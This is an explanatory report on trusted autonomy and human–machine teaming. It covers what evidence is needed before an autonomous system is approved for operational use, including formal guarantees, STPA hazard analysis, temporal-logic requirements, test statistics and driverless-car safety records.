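# Trusted Autonomy and Human–Machine Teaming: What Must Be Proved Before an Autonomous System Is Given an Operational Role

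## Trusted autonomy, human–machine teams and formal guarantees: the basic ideas

Trusted autonomy is autonomy that people rely on in uncertain conditions, ideally because someone has shown that the system deserves their trust. The field draws on robotics, artificial intelligence, psychology, philosophy and human-factors engineering. Its technical questions mostly serve the decision whether to let a driverless vehicle, an uncrewed aircraft, a robot or a software agent do a job where a wrong choice can injure people. The developer asks an official, such as a regulator, a safety engineer or a military commander, for approval. The official must answer yes, no, or yes within limits, on evidence that cannot cover every situation the system will meet.

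Sometimes nobody properly decides whether an autonomous system should be given an operational role. The Defense Science Board, which gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, reported in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the autonomous functions then in use had bypassed the formal test process because of urgent wartime needs. Troops often first learned to use the systems in combat, and used them in ways the developers had not foreseen. The Board wanted more autonomy, and it listed among the obstacles the doubt of commanders and operators that the machines would work as intended in every situation. Good evidence would have helped to keep bad systems out of service and to persuade people to use good ones.

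### Automation and autonomy

In *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*, Abbass, Scholz and Reid (2018) distinguish autonomy from automation by uncertainty. Automation is enough in predictable surroundings, where designers can list the conditions a machine will meet and fix its response to each. Autonomy becomes necessary when they cannot write that list. An autonomous system is therefore a machine or program that chooses its own actions, within a delegated task, in conditions its designers could not fully list. Abbass and colleagues also require the system to persist, because an agent destroyed by its first action has shown little autonomy.

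Under this definition, an official wants an autonomous system for situations where the developer cannot list every condition and test the machine in each, so the evidence about it stays incomplete. If the developer could do so, a simpler machine would probably be enough.

The Defense Science Board described autonomy as a capability that makes some action of a system automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing, and it insisted that people supervise all such systems at some level. Its best-known advice was therefore to stop grading machines by "levels of autonomy" and to treat autonomy as collaboration between people and systems. A mission involves many functions at once, and a system may operate at a different level for each. An uncrewed aircraft, for example, may hold its course unaided while a person chooses what the camera looks at. The Board also thought the levels had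 led designers to focus on the computer rather than on how people and machines divide the work, which may change from one phase of a mission to the next.

Not everyone has followed this advice. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a research survey by Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), still defines autonomy as a higher level of automation, marked by independence from human intervention. This definition is harmless in a rough product description, but it is a poor basis for approval because "highly autonomous" does not specify which decisions the machine makes or who can overrule them.

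### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system does what people rely on it to do, while trust is a person's attitude to the system. In the foreword to the volume by Abbass and colleagues, Alex Zelinsky, then Australia's Chief Defence Scientist, wondered why robots were still so rare. He suggested that they might cope badly with open environments, lack intelligence, or fail to win people's trust. The first two would be faults in the machine, but people may still distrust a machine after it has been improved.

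Abbass and colleagues argue that trustworthiness is necessary but not sufficient for people to trust an agent with tasks in complex environments. It is not sufficient because people can underuse systems that work. The Defense Science Board found, for example, that US forces were making too little use of automatic landing and other functions that already worked. Trustworthiness is necessary only for reliance to be justified, since people do rely on machines that do not deserve it (the evidence on human supervision bears on how often and why). The goal is calibrated trust, meaning reliance that rises and falls with how well the system performs in the situation at hand. An official who learns from a survey that operators are content with a system therefore has evidence that they trust it, but very little evidence that it is trustworthy.

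Abbass and colleagues add that trust between human and machine has to be mutual. For example, a vehicle that hands control back to its driver depends on the driver being awake, so its software needs to estimate whether they are.

In a more pessimistic chapter of the volume by Abbass and colleagues, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu prove, under a set of formal assumptions, that an agent that is both autonomous and creative will tend to be untrustworthy in the eyes of a fully informed rational observer. The result depends heavily on how they formalise "creative" and "autonomous", and it does not show that any particular machine is untrustworthy. Abbass and colleagues conclude from it that engineers must build in limits, because good behaviour will not arise on its own.

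### What makes a team

A human–machine team consists of people and autonomous systems whose tasks depend on each other and who adjust to each other while working. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) defines an agent as dependent when it lacks a capacity (knowledge, skill, ability or a resource such as battery charge) that it needs to do an activity competently alone. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships through which the parties manage these dependencies in a joint activity.

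Their example is a blind person and a guide dog. The person relies on the dog to see the way, and therefore also needs to be able to control where the dog leads. In machine teams too, one dependency leads to another, and a designer who considers only the first will miss the others.

Johnson and colleagues call a dependency hard when the activity cannot go ahead without it, as a cargo car cannot move without an engine. Soft dependencies are opportunities to do better, such as giving a warning, reporting that one is running late, or mentioning that it has started to rain. They judge, from experience rather than measurement, that the handling of soft dependencies often separates great teams from good ones.

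Three requirements follow for the design:

- Observability: each party makes the relevant parts of its status, and of what it knows about the task and the surroundings, visible to the others, who must be able to interpret them.
- Predictability: each party acts regularly enough that the others can plan around it.
- Directability: each party can influence what the others do, by orders or by something milder such as advice or a warning.

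An earlier chapter, *How to make automated systems team players*, had named only observability and directability, and treated being able to see what the machine will do next as part of observability. It also argued that many joint systems perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that communicate poorly. An official who sees good results from such a system should ask how much of them is due to the operator.

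Johnson and colleagues cite as support a field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen of scientists working with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, so they lacked the context to sort out problems and were often puzzled by its decisions. These difficulties fit observability and predictability well, although Johnson and colleagues made the connection afterwards and the study was not designed to test it. They also warn that too much of each quality can be as bad as too little, so a designer should aim for just enough to support the relationships the team needs.

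### In the loop and on the loop

Directability depends partly on when a person can intervene. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot carry out a given function until a person decides or approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and may step in. Abbass and colleagues note an advantage of having a human on the loop, which is that a person who states a goal and gets a plan back can oversee more machines than one who must take part in every action.

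The arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system waits, so inattention delays the action, whereas with a human on the loop, the system goes ahead and any error gets through. Some designs fall between the two. Johnson and colleagues describe a system by Fong in which a robot asks its operator questions, such as whether the objects ahead are rocks, and decides for itself if no answer comes in time, so the human is in the loop only when they answer quickly enough.

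The Defense Science Board observed that one system may need a person in the loop for some functions while its operators delegate others entirely. The claim that "there is a human in the loop" is therefore incomplete until someone names the function. Even then, it describes how the controls are arranged and does not establish that the person catches errors.

### The objection to "teammate"

Some researchers dislike describing humans and machines as teams. In the book extract *Hitting the Books*, a critic proposes the term "tele-bots" for devices under human control and objects that computers are not responsible participants, either legally or morally. Unlike a human teammate, a robot cannot answer for a grave mistake, and people who speak of it as a colleague may come to feel that it bears some of the blame, even though blaming a machine helps no one.

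Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, also worry that "partner" implies that machines have features they lack, but they prefer to distinguish kinds of interaction rather than reject the word. If person and machine share no goal, their interaction is only coordination, in which each takes account of the other. If they share a goal set by the human, it is collaboration when people have anticipated and programmed the machine's whole range of behaviour, and cooperation when they have not. Social partnership, in which people act together intentionally, requires participants who are broadly on a par with each other. Under this scheme, an autonomous system working towards its operators' goal is cooperating with them, which Schmidt and Loidolt accept as partnership only in a weak sense.

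Some people defend calling a machine a teammate. In McCarthy's *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a discussion on a forum for human-factors professionals, one reply argued that a machine can be a teammate in the way an animal can, like a member of another species with its own role in a common task. The review *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2022) notes that people engage socially with almost everything they interact with, but it contrasts machines with animals in terms of shared experience.

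The objection about responsibility seems right, but humans and machines can still be a "team" in the engineering sense, because their tasks can depend on each other without the parties sharing blame. The objection does rule out approving a machine when no particular person is responsible for it. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) calls the machine a teammate in its title, yet recommends that every AI system have a documented human owner, "not a committee", who is accountable for its performance.

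### Verification, validation, testing and proof

Developers bring several forms of evidence, and a motorised garage door can illustrate the differences between them. The door has a light beam across its opening, 15 centimetres above the ground. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must always, never or eventually do. The specification for this door is that the motor never drives it down while anything interrupts the beam.

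Verification means checking that the door meets this specification. Validation means checking that the specification suits its purpose, which is to keep the door from hitting people. A door can pass verification and fail validation, in which case the fault is in the specification.

Testing means running the real door, or a simulation of it, in chosen cases, for example by putting a box in the beam, pressing the button and watching what happens. A test on the real door includes the actual motor and wiring, but testing covers only the cases somebody tried. For a proof, an engineer writes a mathematical model of the controller and shows that the specification holds in every case the model contains. If the controller has four states (open, closing, closed, reversing) and the beam has two (clear, interrupted), a program can search all eight combinations for a violation. This is called model checking.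 It is one form of formal verification, which means showing by mathematical proof or exhaustive search that a model or program meets its specification. The result covers every case in the model, but not faults the model leaves out, such as a loose wire.

### What a guarantee promises

A formal guarantee is a proved statement that a system has a certain property if certain assumptions hold. For the door, the guarantee might be that it never comes down on anyone, provided that everyone in the doorway interrupts the beam and the sensor and motor behave as the model describes.

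Now a child lies on the drive and reaches in under the beam for a ball. The beam stays clear and the door comes down on the child's arm. The guarantee was true, and it is still true, because it covered only situations in which everyone in the doorway interrupts the beam. It was simply of no use to the child. Write A for the assumptions. The chance of harm on any one closing then obeys

P(harm) ≤ P(A fails) + P(harm, given that A holds).

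The proof reduces the last term to zero but does not change the term before it. If an arm lies below the beam in one closing out of 2,000, and the family closes the door four times a day, the assumption will fail about once every 500 days, however much more work goes into the proof.

Guarantees come in three kinds. The one above is proved for all cases that satisfy its assumptions. Another kind is proved with a probability. If the sensor misses an interruption at most once in 100,000 closings, the engineer can prove only that the door ignores an interrupted beam no more often than that, and the result is as good as the sensor figure, which may have come from a warm laboratory. (A percentage in such a statement can also express confidence in an estimate drawn from a sample of tests. That is a different quantity from the chance of an accident, and readers easily confuse them.)

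The last kind is enforced while the system runs. A separate device measures the force on the door's lower edge and reverses the motor before the force becomes harmful, whatever the main controller commands. In this approach, called runtime assurance, a simple, checked monitor tracks an unproven controller and switches to a safe backup before the system crosses a limit. It assumes that the monitor detects the problem in time and that the reversal works. These assumptions differ from the beam's, and the device would have protected the child's arm.

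Autonomous systems make every part of the statement harder to establish. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of three workshops in the United States, lists what has limited the use of formal methods on these systems. The environment is partly unknown and can change unpredictably, which weakens the assumptions. Components that learn may pick up unsafe behaviour or grow too complex to analyse, so the system itself is hard to model. Clear requirements are often missing, which leaves the property vague. People also share the decisions, and something can go wrong at each handover between person and machine.

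Topcu and colleagues conclude that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, and that its makers must state plainly what it does and does not guarantee. For the official, the argument's assumptions therefore become conditions of approval. They help define the operational domain (the places, conditions and tasks for which a system is approved), and someone needs to check that each assumption still holds once the system is in use.

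## Defining the role and writing requirements that can be checked

A formal guarantee covers only the property that someone wrote down. "The robot is safe around people" is useless as a requirement because engineers cannot prove it and nobody has agreed what would violate it. Before writing a better one, the developer and the official need to settle what the system will do, where it will do it, which decisions it will make by itself, and who can overrule it and how quickly. They can then identify how it could hurt someone, set a limit on how often that may happen, and write requirements precise enough to check.

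### The role of an inspection robot

Consider a wheeled robot that photographs pumps and pipes in a plant where people also work. The robot is invented, and so are its figures:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Robot's speed | 1.5 m/s |
| Delay before braking starts | 0.3 s |
| Braking | 1.5 m/s² |
| Workers' walking speed | 1.6 m/s |
| Meetings with a worker | one per operating hour |
| Requests to the remote operator | one per ten operating hours |
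| Tolerable rate of harmful contact | one per million operating hours |

The robot has a camera, with software trained to detect people in the picture. A separate laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is ahead and applies the brake if the object is too close, though the scanner cannot distinguish a worker from a pallet. When the robot cannot resolve a situation, it stops and refers the decision to a remote operator. The operator can override the camera system, which may have misclassified a coat on a hook as a person, but cannot override the scanner.

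*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real project, in which a small robot takes pictures in radioactive areas of a nuclear plant. The robot's proposed design includes a safety system that runs in parallel with the control system and is physically separate from it.

The plant delegates to its robot the choice of route, the order of the inspections and the speed up to the maximum, but not the decision to drive on when the scanner has found something close. The robot needs 1.3 seconds to stop from full speed (0.3 s of delay and 1 s of braking), so a remote operator would have to notice a worker on a screen, understand the danger and press a button well before the robot reached the worker. The role description should therefore not rely on the operator to prevent collisions. It should require the operator's judgement only while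 the robot is standing still, when a slow answer only delays the robot.

The next step is to define the operational domain, which here means these aisles, a dry and level floor, the lights on, and adults who walk rather than run. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells applicants to consider the aircraft's full normal operating envelope, including any changes to it in an emergency. Under this guidance, conditions in service should be no harsher than those for which the equipment has qualified. By the same rule, if the developer has tested the robot's camera only by day, the night shift is outside the domain.

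### Finding the hazards

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. Traditional methods divide the system into components, identify how each could fail, and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, object that this misses accidents in which no component failed. For example, when the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, the sensors on them falsely signalled a touchdown. Engineers knew such sensors would do this, but nobody had put it into the software's requirements, so the software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

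Their alternative, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats safety as a matter of control and has four steps.

1. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, such as injury to a worker, and the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is that the robot is moving towards a person who is too close for it to stop in time. Inverting the hazard gives a safety constraint.
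2. The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what and what feedback returns.
3. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to end it too soon. It is dangerous, for instance, for the operator to override the camera while a worker is kneeling in front of the robot.
4. The analyst works out how this could come about. The picture on the operator's screen may be two seconds old, or the worker may be below its lower edge. The operator, the camera and the network could all be working as specified.

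The lander fits this scheme well. In his course slides, *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) traces the crash to the computer's command to disable the thrusters in mid-air, which it gave because its internal model wrongly indicated that the craft was on the ground.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found everything the older methods found and more, at lower cost. They developed and teach the method, and they refer readers to workshops at their own university for some of the comparisons, so the claim needs independent support. STPA's last step, building scenarios, also depends on the analyst's imagination. Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal structure for this step in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, partly because new practitioners get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

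STPA produces constraints but no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas think this is right, because software and people do not fail at random the way a worn bearing does. The official still has to decide how much risk to accept.

### How rarely harm must happen

In aviation the tolerable rate depends on how bad the outcome would be. The FAA's guidance for large aircraft gives these limits for each failure condition, as an average over flight hours:

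| Severity | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries, significantly more work for the crew | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

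The FAA expects an event with a probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour to happen perhaps a few times in the life of all aircraft of one type, and an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ never to happen. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the 10⁻⁹ figure comes from the objective for all systems together, which is less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. The 100 is a round assumption, so the 10⁻⁹ figure is approximate.

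IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic and programmable systems, grades protective functions by four safety integrity levels. For a function in frequent or continuous use, level 1 means between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Each higher level divides these limits by ten, giving 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ at level 4. For a function needed no more than once a year, the levels instead specify the probability that it fails when needed, from 10⁻²–10⁻¹ at level 1 down to 10⁻⁵–10⁻⁴ at level 4. These figures describe failures of the protection, so how often people get hurt also depends on how often they need protecting.

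The robot's limit of one harmful contact in a million hours covers all causes together. Since the robot meets a worker every hour, at most one meeting in a million may end in harm. Suppose the scanner's braking function fails unnoticed and, pessimistically, that the next meeting then ends in a contact. The function may therefore fail at most once in a million hours, which requires at least level 2. If it only just meets level 2, its failures could use up the whole limit and leave no allowance for other causes. The plant's limit is also looser than the one aviation would apply to a serious injury, so the owner should have a reason to think that most contacts at this speed would be less severe.

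At the allowed rate, a single robot running day and night would harm somebody about once every 114 years. A hundred robots would harm somebody about every 14 months, so the official might want to know how many the plant intends to buy.

Calculated failure rates deserve some suspicion. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The FAA does not rely on numbers alone. It does not allow any single failure to lead to a catastrophe, however improbable the applicant thinks that failure is, and it does not necessarily accept meeting the numerical target as sufficient evidence. For functions too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA lets applicants guard against design errors through a disciplined development process, whose rigour increases with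 how severe a malfunction would be.

### Always, eventually and until

A tolerable rate tells the engineers how reliable a behaviour must be, but not what the behaviour is. For that they can use linear temporal logic, which treats a run of the system as a sequence of moments and describes it with a few operators:

- *always p*: p is true now and at every later moment.
- *eventually p*: p is true now or at some later moment.
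- *p until q*: q is true now or at some later moment, and p is true at every moment before that.

Logicians write these as □p, ◇p and p U q. The ordinary "until" requires q to happen at some point. A weaker version is also satisfied by a run in which q never happens, as long as p stays true forever. The English word "until" can mean either, so the engineer has to choose which one the requirement uses.

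**"The robot must brake for people."** The engineer first needs to decide how close is too close. While stopping, the robot travels 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 m before the brake takes hold and 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 m after that. A worker walking towards it covers 1.6 × 1.3 = 2.08 m in the same time. The total is 3.28 m. Let *near* mean that something in the robot's path is within 3.28 m, and *brake* that the brake is on. (The robot approaches the pumps at a crawl, where a shorter distance is enough, but that can be left aside.) The engineer might now write

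always (near → eventually brake)

where the arrow means "if … then". This looks like a faithful translation, but it allows the robot to run into the worker, finish its round and brake when it gets back to the charger, because "eventually" sets no deadline. With a deadline, the formula becomes

always (near → within 0.3 s, brake)

which still allows the robot to tap the brake and drive on. The brake has to stay on for as long as something is near:

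always (near → within 0.3 s, (brake until not near))

This needs the weak "until", since the worker may decide to stay where they are.

**"After stopping for a person, the robot waits for the all-clear."** Let *held* mean that the robot has come to rest because the camera detected someone, *still* that its wheels are not turning, and *released* that the camera no longer detects anyone or the operator has overridden it. The formula is

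always (held → (still until released))

again with the weak "until", because the strong one would include a promise that somebody releases the robot, which the robot cannot keep if the operator has gone to lunch. The operator's override appears only in this formula and not in the one for braking. If the scanner still measures something near, the brake stays on whatever the operator does.

**"The robot inspects every pump on its list."** For each pump, this is

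always (listed → eventually inspected)

The plant needs a requirement of this kind because a robot that never leaves its charger satisfies the other two. Here "eventually" is a fair translation, but no finite test can show a violation, because the robot might still inspect the pump after the test ends. A plant manager would probably prefer "by the end of the shift", which someone can check.

### Contracts between components

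The braking requirement applies to the whole robot, but different suppliers may build the scanner and the brakes. A contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. Farrell and colleagues call this a fundamental pattern that many specifications follow.

The scanner's contract could assume that anyone approaching comes into view at least 3.28 m away, and guarantee a signal within a certain time after they cross that distance. The brakes' contract could assume a signal and a dry floor, and guarantee that the robot starts slowing at 1.5 m/s² within a certain time of the signal. The engineer then checks that the two times add up to no more than 0.3 s and that something guarantees each assumption. The scanner guarantees the signal, but no component guarantees the dry floor or the clear view.

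The operational domain has to include wet floors and blind corners. If a wet floor halves the braking, the robot needs 5.63 m instead of 3.28 m. A worker who steps out from behind a tank 2 m ahead is already too close when the scanner can first measure the distance. The plant would have to slow the robot at blind corners or keep it away from them.

Engineers also have to watch for circular contracts. Suppose the camera's contract guarantees that it will detect people if the robot is moving slowly, and the navigation software's contract guarantees that the robot will move slowly if the camera has detected someone. Both contracts would be met even if the robot drove at full speed into a person it had not detected.

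### Structured English

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) is meant to help plant engineers, who rarely write temporal logic, and logicians, who rarely know much about equipment such as pumps. Users write requirements in a restricted English with fields for the scope, condition, component, timing and response, and FRET generates a temporal-logic formula and a diagram of its meaning. The robot's braking requirement might begin as "when near Robot shall within 0.3 seconds satisfy brake", with a further line to keep the brake on. *Safe-ROS* (2025) includes this step in its architecture for autonomous robots, using FRET to turn the safety requirement into a formula that a model checker can use.

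Restricted English does not prevent mistranslation. According to Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, FRET uses "eventually" when the writer leaves the timing field empty. An engineer who forgot the deadline would therefore get the very formula that lets the robot brake after the collision. The diagram might reveal the mistake, if somebody looks at it. (Language models can also draft such translations, and somebody has to check those too.)

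Farrell and colleagues describe four projects that used FRET. For an aircraft engine controller, an industrial partner supplied 14 requirements in ordinary English, which grew to 42 as the team talked to the engineers and studied the test cases, so the original 14 had evidently left out much of what the engineers knew. For a lung ventilator, the team expressed 121 of 142 requirements in FRET. They also lacked a way to say "for every sensor" and found it awkward to describe changes from one operating mode to another. Their partners said that the diagrams and restricted English helped them see their systems from new angles. This is encouraging, but the team did not compare FRET with another method.

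FRET users can record that a detailed requirement belongs to a more general one, but the tool does not check that meeting the detailed requirements is enough to meet the general one. CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project outline from a robotics consortium at the US Naval Postgraduate School, goes further and claims that no current method links the properties people want a whole system to have to software requirements that engineers can formalise and verify, particularly in human–machine teams. This seems too strong as a general claim, since STPA and contracts both offer ways to link them. But analysts have to do much of this work by hand, and nothing guarantees that they have found every requirement that matters.

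### A robot that removes space debris

In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) applied these methods to a robot arm that was already almost complete. The arm, mounted on a service spacecraft, has to find a good place to grip a spent rocket motor, take hold of it and pull it closer. The team began with two general requirements, to grasp the target at the best point and to avoid colliding with it, and developed them into a set of 20 written in FRET.

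The team proved some of the requirements on a mathematical model of the software. One was that the cloud of points describing the target's surface must never be empty, a checkable substitute for requiring that the cloud be good enough to find a grip. A filter that removed distant points could have emptied the cloud, so the team changed their model to return the unfiltered cloud in that case. This satisfies the requirement, but the next component could then search for a grip among background points.

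For other requirements the team built monitors, programs that read the logs of a run and report violations. In simulation the system met its requirements. On a physical testbed, with real arms and a real gripper, the monitors reported two violations:

- The arm was to pull the target by 0.3 to 0.5 cm, but its own safety mode enforced a shorter pull. The team lowered the minimum to 0.2 cm.
- The gripper was to apply 180 newtons. This was the most it could produce, and it did not always reach it. The team changed the requirement to between 100 and 180 newtons, a range they had found by experiment.

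Both original figures required performance that the hardware could not reliably deliver, and the simulator did not include those limits. Simulation can still find faults. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, cites a study in which a crude simulation reproduced all but one of 33 bugs from a robot's field test. A simulation can reproduce software bugs quite well, but it can reveal a weak gripper only if someone has modelled that weakness.

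The changes to the requirements are harder to judge. Correcting an unrealistic figure is sensible. When the team deliberately reduced the grip to 40 newtons, the target slipped and the monitors detected the slip. But if developers relax a requirement until the system passes, passing is weak evidence that the system can do its job. An official would want a reason to believe that 100 newtons will hold the target in orbit, and that reason should be independent of what this gripper can do.

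Three of the 20 requirements had neither a proof nor a monitor. One was that the target must be motionless. The target was kept still on the testbed, but Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed system would need a way to detect whether the target is moving.

### Requirements that resist formal statement

A requirement such as "the camera software recognises a person" is hard to check because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels are a person. If someone could, the developer would not have needed to train the software on examples. Luckcuck mentions that researchers instead check whether two pictures that look identical to a human get the same classification. This check is precise and useful, but software that misses every person in every picture would also pass it.

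The developer can replace the definition with a statistical requirement, for example that the software misses no more than a stated share of the people in a specified collection of pictures. The collection then in effect defines a person, so if it contains nobody who is kneeling or carrying a large box, the requirement does not cover them. The robot's designers have also reduced its reliance on the camera. The scanner needs no definition of a person because it makes the robot brake for anything nearby, although this means the robot sometimes stops for a pallet.

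"Use proportionate force" is difficult for a different reason. Force is easy to measure, but whether it is proportionate depends on its purpose and the alternatives, so people who agree on the measurements can still disagree about proportionality. The law may also set its own standard. Engineers usually substitute something narrower, such as a limit in newtons, a list of forbidden actions, or a rule that a person decides. A limit in newtons suits a gripper that only handles rocket motors. If the same gripper might close on a hand, a force that is right for the motor could break fingers, so the requirement would have to depend on recognising a person.

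## How much testing and operating experience can show

Testing the real machine can expose faults that nobody thought to model, such as the weak gripper on the debris-removal arm. Such testing also does not require a complete specification, because observers can recognise a bad outcome even if no requirement described it.

Reuters reported in August 2025 on two accidents in US Navy tests of uncrewed boats. In one, off California, a boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix its software, a second boat ran into it and vaulted over its deck. In the other, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. A person familiar with the tests blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. Such communication faults appear only when the products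 run together, so each supplier's own tests can miss them.

A test in which nothing goes wrong is harder to interpret than a failed one, which usually shows that something needs fixing.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that the inspection robot has harmful contacts at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that one contact does not make another more or less likely. The chance of T hours without any contact is then e^(−λT). A tester who wants 95% confidence chooses T so that a robot at the tolerable limit, or worse, would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

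e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3.0/λ

With a limit of one harmful contact per million hours, the robot needs about 3.0 million hours without such a contact, which would take 100 robots running nonstop 3.4 years. If one contact occurs in that time, the tester has to include the probability of either zero or one contact, so the condition becomes e^(−λT)(1 + λT) ≤ 0.05. Meeting it requires about 4.7 million hours in total, or 5.4 years for the same 100 robots.

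A developer is more likely to offer about 2,000 clean hours, roughly 12 weeks of one robot running day and night. This supports an upper limit of 3.0/2,000, or 1.5 harmful contacts per thousand hours, which is 1,500 times the rate the plant tolerates. A robot with 100 times the tolerated rate would pass such a trial 82% of the time.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record, not that the system has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. Even a robot that only just meets the limit has a 5% chance of getting through 3.0 million clean hours, while one ten times safer has a 74% chance. The developer therefore needs a robot much safer than the limit requires to have a reasonable chance of passing.

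The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If the same few workers walk the same aisles every day, the robot is partly repeating one test, and 3.0 million hours provide less evidence than the formula implies. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what an assessor can claim in such cases. Surprisingly, it finds that a few failures can allow confidence in a given limit to keep growing towards certainty. A plausible reason is that an occasional failure suggests that the tests varied, whereas an unbroken run of successes could come from tests that were all alike.

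### Rates too low to test

Three well-known papers apply this kind of arithmetic to systems that people might actually want to approve.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines software whose failure could bring down an aircraft. At aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the formula requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. The paper also considers whether testing could be reduced by having separate teams write several versions of a program, which then vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But separate programmers may make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and showing that they have not takes about as much testing as the scheme was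 meant to save. The robot's camera and scanner may not fail independently either, since a cloud of steam could blind both.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that an observer who began with no strong view of the failure rate, and then saw T hours without a failure, should give roughly even odds on another T hours without one. The robot's 2,000 hours without a failure would therefore justify about a 50% chance of 2,000 more. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as a good development process, and concluded that adding it to the test record would still not be enough to show that a system meets the most demanding targets.

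The RAND study *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far driverless cars must drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were then killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving round the clock at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires data on about 96 deaths.

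The arithmetic in these papers is sound, and it applies to ruling out rare events by testing alone. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a large fleet can provide useful data on injuries much sooner.

### The record of a driverless fleet

Waymo's driverless taxis have nearly reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. The company's public record, *Safety Impact*, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

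| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The top row is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Luck is a poor explanation for the difference, even with so few crashes. If Waymo's true rate were high enough that nine or more such crashes would be expected over this distance, a count as low as three would be quite unlikely.

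Waymo's crash counts come from reports that the US road-safety regulator requires, and the human rates come from police records and traffic estimates for the same counties. Waymo excludes freeways, gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything favours the human drivers. It also counts the vehicles in human crashes rather than the crashes, because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles and dividing crashes by the miles of all vehicles would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.

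The company chose these methods, although it has published them in a peer-reviewed journal and lets anyone download the data. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide a more independent check in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read the written accounts of 736 crashes of highly automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). These judgements are subjective, but the 64 crashes include every one rated "maybe".

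The results for individual cities show how much the choice of comparison matters. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. The lower estimate covers a wider region that includes Oakland and is not corrected for unreported crashes. Waymo's rate in the city, 0.67, is about half the lower estimate, so it still compares favorably with human drivers, although the size of its advantage is uncertain. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this result came from two crashes.

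Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among drivers generally, and 90% fewer than among drivers of recent cars. The study adds a different kind of data, but it is not an independent assessment because the insurer Swiss Re carried it out with Waymo.

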